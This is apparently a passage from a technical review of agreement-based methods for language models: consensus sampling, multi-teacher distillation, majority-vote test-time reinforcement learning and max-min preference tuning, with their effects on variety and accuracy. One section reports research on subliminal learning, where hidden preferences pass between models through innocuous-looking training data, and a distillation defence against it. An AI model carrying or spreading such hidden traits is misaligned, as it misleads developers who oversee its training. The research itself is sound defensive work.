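where ρ is the chance that a fallback answer is harmful. Cui and colleagues argue that the added term becomes negligible as R grows. With the overlap of 0.000035 calculated for long texts, however, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still above 99.9% after ten rounds. The extra protection almost disappears in the cases where the original method would have abstained.

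The fallback could also make answers more generic. Each hard-to-predict word lowers a text's probability, so choosing the answer with the highest total probability favours short, predictable replies. Some prompts that would have ended in abstention could instead get a stock response. Cui and colleagues did not measure the content or variety of the answers.

### Asking a person when plausible models disagree

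Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the leftover probability to ask for help. Their program learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator. It starts with many possible models of how that person makes decisions and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever it sees the person act. It then chooses an action as follows:

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
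2. Give each action the smallest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Use whatever probability is left to hand the decision to the demonstrator.

With s = 1 and R = 1, consensus sampling uses the same arithmetic as this program but abstains where the program asks. Unlike the models in consensus sampling, the program's models are competing guesses about one person, so the program can learn which are wrong, and disagreement falls as it observes more decisions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of asking tends to zero over time.

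In their illustration, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients by choosing four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Because clients want variety, the agent chooses at random, with different probabilities for each client. The program considered about half a million possible models of the agent. It was run 20 times, and each run had 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of them with a request. The program asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. That is far below the proved limit on queries, which contains the factor 1/α³, or 10⁴² in this example.

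The method can preserve choices that other uses of the minimum remove. Suppose the two models in the hobby example are guesses about one person, and the first is right. The program suggests walking with probability 0.4 and cooking with probability 0.3, and asks the person the remaining 30% of the time. The person suggests beekeeping in 30% of those cases, so beekeeping makes up 9% of all suggestions, compared with none under rescaling or abstention. The suggestions have an entropy of 1.33 bits, compared with 0.99 for the rescaled minimum and 1.57 for the person. Once the program rules out the second model, its suggestions are exactly as varied as the person's.

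This depends on having someone to ask and on the models considered including the demonstrator's true way of deciding, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Their guarantees limit how often the program causes events that would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator, but the program may still miss some things that only the demonstrator would have done.

### Abstaining, hedging and being vague

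A system that is unsure where Alan Turing was born could give no answer, say "probably London", or say "England". The first reply abstains, the second hedges a specific claim, and the third is confident but less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* measures the last kind of loss by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people).

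*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* uses counts from the Wikidata database to give "born in London" a score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. An abstention scores zero. Adding "probably" to "born in London" would not change its score, because the place and the number of people who fit it stay the same.

Studies differ on how they separate hedging from declining to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, counts a reply that expresses doubt as an answer if it still commits to one, but counts "neither" as an abstention when the question offers two choices. *Clash of Languages* (2026) rates hedging on a five-point scale and gives the highest score to replies so qualified that their position is hard to make out, which is close to not answering.

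*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats abstention as the vaguest possible answer, one that leaves every possibility open. Its method samples many answers from a model, starts with the most common one, and gradually adds similar ones. It then writes a claim broad enough to cover the whole group. When the samples disagree, the method gives a less specific answer instead of declining to answer. For example, it might give a range of years if the samples disagree about a date.

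Consensus sampling can favor vague answers even though it never rewrites an answer. Suppose two models are asked when a bridge opened. One says 1931 80% of the time, the other says 1932 80% of the time, and both otherwise say "in the early 1930s". With s = 1, only the vague answer can pass. Raising the limit from one round to ten cuts abstentions from 80% to 11%, but the method then gives the vague answer 89% of the time, while each model alone would give it only 20% of the time.

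Whether that is a bad trade depends on how reliable the details were. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* tested a method that samples five long answers and merges their consistent content. At the same level of retained information, the share of unsupported claims was on average 16 to 26 percentage points higher in the merged answers than in answers where a model replaced only its own low-confidence claims with vaguer ones. Human and language model judges generally preferred these selectively vaguer answers to the originals.

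## Unanimity, quorums and wording in multi-teacher training

Consensus sampling applies its agreement rule when a user asks a question. Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, a method from Narang and colleagues, applies an agreement rule earlier, when generating the answers a model is trained on. Two of their experiments test whether a habit survives when one source lacks it or when the sources word it differently.

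### Learning from several teachers

The method is a defence against unwanted behaviour that a model picks up unnoticed from fine-tuning data. One example is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs takes on that model's preferences, even if the outputs are unrelated number sequences. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that this happens when both models started from the same parameters, and that removing every visible trace of the preference from the data does not prevent it.

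Narang and colleagues assume that datasets collected separately for one task will share the intended skill but differ in their side effects. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the original model on each dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Combine the teachers' next-token probabilities with an agreement rule, and use the result to write new answers to the training prompts.
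3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the new answers.

In the first test, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 answers for each of two datasets. Every answer ended with a humorous line that began "Joke:". The answers in one dataset also began with "Eagle:" and those in the other with "Topaz:". The joke represented a useful skill, and the prefixes unwanted side effects. A student trained on answers written with the minimum rule ended 301 of 320 answers (94.1%) with a joke line and never used either prefix. Whole-answer consensus sampling abstained on every request in the same test.

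Narang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if its last line had the marker followed by some text. They did not judge whether the jokes were funny.

### Returning to the original model

Besides the minimum, Narang and colleagues propose a base-relative minimum, which compares the teachers with the original model. Before rescaling, a token's score is

- the lowest teacher probability, if every teacher makes the token more likely than the original model does;
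- the highest teacher probability, if every teacher makes it less likely;
- the original model's probability, if the teachers disagree about the direction.

With two teachers, each score is the median of the two teachers' probabilities and the original model's.

Narang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented cases, each with three possible tokens. The table adds the entropy of each distribution.

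| | First case: a, b, c | Entropy | Second case: a, b, c | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.30 bits | 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.30 bits |
| Teacher 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.00 bits | 5%, 92%, 3% | 0.48 bits |
| Teacher 2 | 38%, 0%, 62% | 0.96 bits | 15%, 5%, 80% | 0.88 bits |
| Minimum | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits | 38%, 38%, 23% | 1.55 bits |
| Base-relative minimum | 30%, 23%, 47% | 1.52 bits | 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.30 bits |

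In the first case, both teachers make token a more likely and disagree about the rest. The minimum gives a all the probability, while the base-relative rule triples a's probability and keeps the alternatives. In the second case, the teachers disagree about every token. The base-relative rule returns exactly the original model. The minimum leaves only 13% of the probability, which rescaling multiplies by almost eight. The result resembles neither teacher and is more varied than the original model, so neither rule is always the blander one.

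The student's character can depend on which rule is used. Under the minimum, whatever the teachers still share becomes dominant, even if it is only a stock phrase. Under the base-relative rule, the student keeps the original model's habits wherever the teachers depart from them in different directions. In the earlier hobby example, suppose the original model suggested beekeeping and bell-ringing each 15% of the time. The minimum would remove both, while the base-relative rule would leave both at 15%.

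In an experiment on subliminal learning, the original model's habits returned. One teacher learned from number sequences written by a model told to prefer pandas, and the other from sequences written by a model that preferred eagles. Both also learned to end answers with a joke. The base-relative student kept the joke in 86% of answers. In one set of answers about its favourite animal, it named eagles 19.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. Narang and colleagues count only increases over the original model as unwanted, so they did not count this existing preference for eagles against the student.

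The original models in these experiments had already learned to follow instructions. If that training had made their answers uniform, as it did for the Olmo 3 models, the base-relative rule would restore the uniformity. One sample answer may illustrate this. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a teacher trained on bad medical advice proposed constant surveillance and a ban on religion, while the student proposed eliminating poverty, improving education and promoting sustainable development. The student's answer is much better, but it is also very conventional. Narang and colleagues do not print the original model's answer, so the example can't show whether the rule made the student's answer more conventional.

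The fallback may also weaken skills that all the teachers learned. In another experiment, four teachers learned to identify what a user wanted from a short request and to extract the details. The original model got the whole task right for 30% of requests. The minimum raised this to 62–64%, depending on the mix of teachers, and the base-relative rule to 59–60%. The gap is small, but in the direction one would expect from a rule that partly restores the original model.

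On open questions, the minimum may leave no token with any probability to rescale. Narang and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 two system prompts, one with a mild preference for pandas and one with a mild preference for eagles, and combined the two versions. On questions about favourite animals, the minimum abstained 22% of the time and the base-relative rule 0.5% of the time. The minimum abstained inside or just after the animal's name, where the two versions had no possible next token in common. The service returned only the most likely tokens, which made such gaps more common than they would be with complete probabilities.

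### When one teacher lacks the habit

To test unanimity, Narang and colleagues trained four teachers, each with its own unwanted prefix. Three learned to end answers with a joke. For the fourth, the researchers deleted the joke line from every training answer.

Under the minimum rule, none of 128 answers ended with a joke. Under a quorum of three, which scores each token by its third-highest teacher probability, 104 did. Neither rule produced any of the prefixes. A student trained on the quorum's answers included jokes in 115 of 128, slightly more than the combined teachers.

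A simplified example shows why a single teacher has so much influence. Suppose an answer can either continue with a joke or end. Three teachers give the joke a 90% chance, and the fourth gives it 0.1%. The lowest probabilities are 0.1% for the joke and 10% for ending, so the minimum produces a joke about 1% of the time. The third-highest probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the quorum produces a joke 90% of the time.

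Adding teachers does not have the same effect if they all have the habit. In a pilot with eight such teachers, unanimity kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers and a quorum of three kept it in 122. Some teachers sometimes gave the joke a low probability, but they usually spread the rest over many tokens instead of favouring ending the answer immediately, so the joke could still have the highest score after rescaling. A habit is most at risk when a teacher strongly prefers something else.

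The quorum should be larger than the number of sources likely to share any unwanted behaviour, and no larger than the number that teach the useful behaviour. A developer has to guess both numbers. A quorum rule treats a witty style found in one dataset out of four the same way as the prefix "Eagle:".

Relaxing unanimity has a drawback, which Narang and colleagues measured with medical advice. They combined four teachers, some trained on bad advice and the others on sound advice, in three mixes. Alone, the bad teachers gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 answers, the sound teachers in 2 to 5, and the original model in 1. The table shows the number of bad answers out of 80 under each rule.

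| Bad teachers out of four | Quorum of three | Minimum | Base-relative minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Two | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Three | 36 | 13 | 3 |

With three bad teachers, the quorum produced bad advice almost as often as the bad teachers did alone. With only one, it did better than the minimum, although the test used only 16 different prompts. This may be because unanimity lets a bad teacher block sound wording, just as a sound teacher can block harmful wording. The base-relative rule produced few bad answers with every mix of teachers, since one sound teacher is often enough to return the model to its original behaviour. This protection depends on the original model giving good advice, as it did here.

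Requiring unanimity can do much less harm when sources can revise their answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3 with different expert roles discuss questions until enough of them agreed. Requiring all three to agree, rather than a majority, changed the score by at most 2.3 points on any of six tests. Stricter agreement gave better results on reading questions whose answer was missing from the text. The copies could read one another's messages and revise their answers, whereas the teachers in Narang and colleagues' method have fixed probabilities. The copies may also have agreed easily because they deferred to one another. When they could approve any number of proposals, they often approved all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

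### When the teachers use different words

In the second test, both teachers learned to end with a humorous remark, but one introduced it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". The minimum kept either marker in only 5 of 128 answers. Each teacher gave the other's marker a very low probability, so the minimum usually removed the remark instead of choosing one marker.

Narang and colleagues address this with semantic smoothing, which accounts for agreement in meaning before applying the minimum. At each step, every teacher generates four draft continuations of up to six tokens, and a separate model compares their meanings. If one teacher's draft is similar enough to another's, the method raises the first teacher's probability for the first token of the second teacher's draft. "Humor" can then gain probability under the teacher that learned "Joke", and "Joke" under the teacher that learned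 "Humor".

With the smoothed minimum, 111 of 128 answers ended with a marker, and none had an unwanted prefix. Of the markers, 53 were "Joke:" and 58 were "Humor:", so the rule preserved both wordings, which is the closest this experiment comes to measuring variety. The smoothed base-relative rule kept a marker in only 77 answers. Three students trained on the answers from the smoothed minimum each kept a marker in 110.

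This was an easy test of agreement in meaning because, when a draft began with a label and a colon, the software compared only the label. It had to match "joke" with "humor", but it did not have to compare the jokes themselves. Narang and colleagues say that richer differences in expression would require more care in defining similarity.

Matching by meaning also can't preserve an idea that only one source has. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method that generates several outputs and favours the one most consistent with the others, has the same limitation. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) describes the outliers that MBR avoids as risky because they "may be dramatically better or worse" than the consensus.

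### Agreeing one token at a time

All of these rules compare the teachers at every token, which can itself favour generic text. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* using GPT-2, a small early language model. They gave it two unfinished sentences, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that were likely after both. They multiplied the two probabilities, a milder form of agreement than taking the minimum.

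Multiplying the probabilities of complete endings after the two sentences favoured names such as Carl Sagan, a scientist who also wrote popular books. Multiplying them one token at a time gave more weight to endings such as "a great guy". The word "a" is likely after either sentence, so the token-by-token rule favours it regardless of how each sentence would continue. A name starts with a less common word, even if the full name suits both sentences. Across 200 endings, the whole-ending scores correlated at 0.96 with GPT-2's probabilities for a sentence that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

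This is direct evidence that an agreement rule can make content more generic, although the example is small and its two sentences contain different requests. Teachers trained for one task would probably disagree less. Chan and colleagues also tested larger models on tasks such as mathematics and database queries, where the minimum performed best overall of the four rules compared. They did not test creative writing or conversation.

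The joke marker avoids most of this difficulty because it is a fixed label in a fixed place. *BlockBatch* (2026) compared several attempts by one model to write the same text and found the most agreement on formatting and syntax tokens, and less on tokens that carry the main reasoning. Retaining "Joke:" in 94.1% of answers is therefore weak evidence about whether a sense of humour would survive as well, since humour might appear anywhere in an answer and in any words.

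### Habits that all the sources share

Teachers that share a trait will agree on it, just as reward models that share a bias do. Egan and colleagues study a case in which a single model with a hidden preference writes all the datasets. The useful skills vary from one dataset to the next, while the preference appears in much the same way in all of them. Their method flags the most consistent change across datasets as a possible unwanted trait, which developers can then inspect and remove, whereas an agreement rule would keep it.

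Blandness could spread in the same way. Qwen3-8B wrote the example answers for every source in the joke experiments, so any stock phrases it used were likely to reach all the teachers. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources were artificial and that separately collected datasets may not differ enough for the method to work.

They drew at least four answers to each prompt but did not measure how much those answers differed. One printed example suggests that the jokes may have been repetitive. When asked why exercise is good for you, the combined teachers and the student ended with the same joke, about skeletons that don't fight because they don't have the guts.

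## Using the majority answer as the training reward

Repeated samples from one model are a cheaper source of agreement than separately trained teachers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use them to train a model on questions that have no answer key. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
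2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model on 32 of the responses.

The questions can come from the test on which the model will be judged, since the training never uses the real answers.

This method uses agreement without pessimism, because the most common answer earns the full reward however few votes it has. Training even reinforces each response with that answer more strongly when agreement is weaker. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for the question from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a share f of the responses give the most common answer, each of them gets a training signal of √((1 − f)/f). That signal is 0.33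 when 90% agree and 1.22 when 40% agree.

The method is still a useful test of whether rewarding consensus makes a model's output less varied, because consensus is all it rewards. Researchers have also measured variety in these experiments, but did not in the original studies of reward ensembles.

### How a correct minority answer disappears

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over many other answers. The wrong answer will usually win the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the formula for the optimal tuned model to this kind of reward. If the winning answer has a share p, its share after a full round of training is

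p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

With β = 1, the shares change as follows.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The probability of every answer except the winner shrinks by the same factor, so a correct answer that nearly won the vote loses the same proportion of its probability as a random mistake. The table assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the previous round's model. If it were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer's probability would level off at 64%, though it would still approach 100% at the much smaller values of β that developers often use. Real training takes only a small step each round, so the change is more gradual than in the table.

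Early on, the correct answer can still win a vote by chance. In this example, it would win a single vote about 37% of the time with eight samples and about 17% with 64, so drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples stabilise the vote but cannot correct a majority that is wrong to begin with.

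Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up overtakes the leading answer. In their illustrative case, with two close leaders and eight samples per vote, it does so 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. Among the 1,792 decided questions in the sets they kept training on, no leading answer was overtaken. Votes alone may not determine the winner, because all the answers share the network's parameters, and making unpopular answers less likely can also make one of the leaders less likely.

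### Large gains in accuracy

Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the graduate science questions in GPQA. Averaged across four tests, six models improved by 8 to 24 points. In one run, single responses from the trained model were over 20 points more accurate than majority votes from the original, so the model did more than learn to imitate its first votes. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model on the reasoning behind its majority answers and reports improvements of up to twelve points.

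The method can work even when many of its labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. When that answer was wrong, most other wrong responses differed from it and correctly received no reward. This no longer works when errors cluster on the same answer. In the 40/30 example, only the scattered 30% of responses would get the right reward.

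Some of the gain may not come from finding better answers. He et al. trained a small model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. They also cite an explanation that early gains come from learning the expected output format. Shorter responses may explain some of the gain too. In Zuo et al.'s experiment, responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 620. The limit was 3,072, so some of the original responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

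### Less varied reasoning and fewer second chances

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to find the answer within several attempts. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, comparing majority-only training with their own method, EVOL-RL, which also rewards novelty. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers. Each cell gives the percentage of questions solved on one attempt, then within 16 attempts.

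| Test | Before training | Majority reward only | Majority and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 79.6 / 93.6 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 35.1 / 73.5 | 38.0 / 87.8 |

The identical figures for AIME 2024 show complete collapse. The model answered the same five of the 30 questions (16.7%) correctly every time and never solved the others, so 16 attempts solved no more questions than one. The fall on GPQA is harder to interpret because its questions are multiple choice. Someone guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a lower score can partly mean less guessing.

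During majority-only training, the entropy of the model's next-token choices fell close to zero and stayed there, and its reasoning became shorter. Models often became less likely to solve a problem within several attempts, but not always. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set of problems improved from solving 30.8% of AIME 2025 within 16 attempts to solving 35.9%.

To isolate the effect of the vote, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, rewarding either the majority answer or the correct answer. Entropy fell faster with the majority reward, which suggests that the vote adds to the narrowing that ordinary reinforcement learning causes.

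According to the formula for the optimum, alternative answers will disappear, but reasoning can remain varied because equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that a model can also maximise a correctness reward by giving one response every time. Without a strong KL penalty, the reward does not prevent training from drifting towards that single response.

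EVOL-RL adds a reason to keep different lines of reasoning. It gives each response a novelty score u between 0 and 1, which is lower if the reasoning resembles the average of its group or nearly duplicates another response. The reward is then

- 0.5 + 0.5u for a response with the majority answer;
- −1 + 0.5u for a response with any other answer.

The method also adds an entropy bonus and allows larger updates towards highly rewarded responses. In a model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut success within 16 attempts on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. In the model trained on AIME 2024, the entropy bonus and larger updates mattered more than the novelty reward.

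Any response with the majority answer earns more than even the most original response with a minority answer. In the 40/30 example, the correct minority responses would get at most −0.5, and the wrong majority responses would get at least 0.5. EVOL-RL directly protects different ways of reaching the majority answer, but it helps minority answers only by keeping the model exploring.

### The extinction window

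In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics tests, performance got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made them more consistent on those problems.

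The extinction window is the early period in which a correct answer still gets some of the votes. Lin and colleagues studied the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got wrong or answered less reliably by the end of training. On these problems, the correct answer got about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Some decline was inevitable because the problems were chosen by their final results, but the high starting share shows that the model could often produce the correct answer at first.

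The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's reported overall score, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The problems that got worse lost an average of 63 percentage points of accuracy, which should have lowered the overall score by about 34 points. The two measurements may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings. The direction of the effect fits the 40/30 example, but its size is uncertain.

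### Sharpening what the model already believes

He et al. argue that majority rewards, like other rewards based on a model's own confidence, mostly strengthen the model's existing preferences. They trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence rather than majority agreement. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

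When training used the majority answer as the reward on 17,000 problems, accuracy at first matched that from training on the real answers, then fell while agreement kept rising. Tuning the settings only delayed the fall, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Runs on 512 or more problems collapsed within 600 steps, but runs on 128 or fewer did not. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, which would make the method safer for adapting a model to one test than for general training.

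*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on harder problems led to collapse sooner. Keeping only the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is most likely to be right, prevented collapse over three passes through the data.

Collapse does not always make everything a model writes uniform. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote learned to put the same wrong answer in its final-answer box. Its math scores fell sharply, but its reasoning stayed mostly orderly and its scores on coding and general knowledge hardly changed.

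### Rewarding more than the winner

Several methods try to preserve a correct minority answer for longer. While the majority answer is still changing, Lin and colleagues reduce the main reward and give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. They also skip many updates on problems where the majority seems to have settled after competing with other answers. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for majority-only training.

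Yan and colleagues give the positive reward only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and a lead of more than 12.5 points. The wrong answer in the 40/30 example fails only the second test, but a wrong answer that led by 40% to 10% would pass both. Their method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain, so it still discourages some unusual ones. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% after majority-only training and 4.6% before any training. On another benchmark, a smaller model did slightly worse with their method than with majority-only training.

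In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) reward each answer according to its share of the samples, giving more weight to confident responses. They also add a bonus for confident minority answers. The table applies each rule to the 40/30 example, assuming the model is equally confident in every answer. It leaves out bonuses and small adjustments for uncertainty.

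| Method | Wrong answer, 40% | Correct answer, 30% | A stray answer, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | −1 to −0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | up to 1 | small and positive | 0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | about −0.1 |
| Du and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Under Du and colleagues' rule, the average reward is about 0.25. The correct answer's reward is above that, so training makes the answer more common, but the wrong answer's reward is still higher. Their bonus, α × (1 − share) × (1 − uncertainty), would not help here. If uncertainty is equal across answers, the bonus moves all the rewards closer together without changing their relative spacing, so GRPO's rescaling cancels it. The bonus can help a minority answer overtake the others only if the model reaches that answer more confidently.

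In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues ignore vote counts once they have a list of candidate answers. The model compares one response for each answer and chooses the most plausible, so an answer with 3% of the samples can beat one with 40%. Training with this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points above majority-only training. Developers can also take the vote among different models. Liu used such a vote to choose training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 8.5 points on MATH-500, about the same as the 9.0 points it gained from its own majority vote.

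Most of these comparisons concern accuracy on a single attempt. On an AIME test, a gain of ten points is three questions.

### Questions with several good answers

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so once a model settles on that answer, losing the others does no harm. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems with several valid answers, such as finding the causal structures that could explain a set of observations. They measured the recovery rate, the average share of a problem's valid answers that a model found in a fixed number of attempts.

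After majority-only training, Qwen3-8B recovered 36.9% of valid answers on the causal task, 26.0% on a task about logical expressions and 9.1% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures. In several versions of the three-dimensional task, almost every answer was correct, but the models kept giving the same one. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had the same recovery rates on the causal and three-dimensional tasks, with no variation across five training runs. One would expect this if both models had settled on a single valid answer to each problem.

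A version of majority training designed to reward varied reasoning did not solve this, recovering 9.5% on the three-dimensional task. Zhang and colleagues instead have the model check each different answer against the problem's conditions, then give larger rewards to rare verified answers. This raised recovery to 57.1%, slightly above a method that used the real answers. On a set of mathematics problems with several solutions, their method recovered 44.3%, compared with 34.4% for majority-only training, but the model had recovered more before any training.

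The tasks behind these results are closer to writing and advice than ordinary mathematics is, but a model can still check the answers. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable way to count votes, since two essays will almost never match. For a similar reason, *SARL* (2026) leaves majority voting out of its tests on open-ended questions. It rewards the structure of the reasoning instead, and reports creative writing scores 8.5% to 11.8% higher than the original model's.

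A developer could still use voting by grouping responses with similar meanings. He et al. describe a method that does this and rewards each response by its group's share of the samples. If a model compared time to a river in 90% of its metaphors and to weaving in 3%, each river metaphor would receive a reward of 0.9 and each weaving metaphor 0.03. Training would therefore favour the river metaphor, even though neither is an error.

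A stronger model would not necessarily avoid this problem. Qwen3-4B lost few correct answers in Lin and colleagues' mathematics experiments because its majority answer was usually right from the start. But a model that writes better can still favour one metaphor, and an accuracy test would not detect the loss of the others. The same could happen with advice. If a model recommended accepting a job offer in 60% of its responses and declining it in 40%, a majority reward would push it towards always recommending acceptance, even if both recommendations were reasonable. If it most often suggested consulting a professional, the reward would favour that instead. None of these experiments measured hedging, so whether majority rewards make advice more cautious remains untested.

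## Taking the minimum over groups of people

Majority-vote training favours the answer that most of a model's samples support. Ordinary preference tuning can similarly favour the answers that most people prefer, because it fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Taking the minimum score over groups of people works against this, because a model then scores well only if it serves every group reasonably well, including the smallest.

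A lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how an averaging objective differs from a max-min objective. Suppose a change to a model gives 80% of people one more point each and takes one point each from the other 20%, who were already worse off. The average rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so an averaging objective accepts the change, but a max-min objective rejects it because the minimum falls by one point. An averaging objective accepts any trade of this kind if fewer than half of the people lose a point.

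### What pooled comparisons leave out

A pooled reward model may not even favour the answer with the best average. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, with enough data, standard reward modelling ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The score reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly.

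The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information wastes the time of 80% of users, a loss of one point each, and gives each of the others a benefit of 20 points. Including it then gives an average benefit of 3.2 points, but four in five comparisons favor the answer without it, so preference tuning teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The advice becomes more generic as well as less fair, because it lacks a detail that few users need.

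### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The best-known method for protecting such a minority comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the alignment gap, which is the reward a group would get from a model tuned for that group alone, minus the reward it gets from a model tuned on everyone's comparisons. They prove that

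alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η) / β²,

where η is the group's share of the population, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and C collects several constants. The term ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences, so it is the same for both. The lower limit for a group with 20% of the population is then four times the limit for a group with 80%.

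The theorem shows that a pooled reward fails distinctive minorities, but it doesn't show that a max-min objective solves this problem. If two groups have different ideal models, no single model can match both, whatever objective it is trained on.

The method itself has four steps:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
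3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its own group, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. During reinforcement learning, repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model to raise it.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to find hidden groups in data. Developers don't need to know anyone's age or background, but they do need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Step 4 aims to maximise

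min over groups g of [average of r_g(y) under p] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

### Majority and minority results

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. A majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. The reviews became very positive but stayed long with a single reward model, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short.

A short, positive review satisfies both preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can take a minority's preference into account, but not what happens when groups want incompatible things.

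The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with different preferences. For one pair, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group. It agreed with the second group 70.4% of the time when the groups were the same size, 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and 42.0% when the first group was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing.

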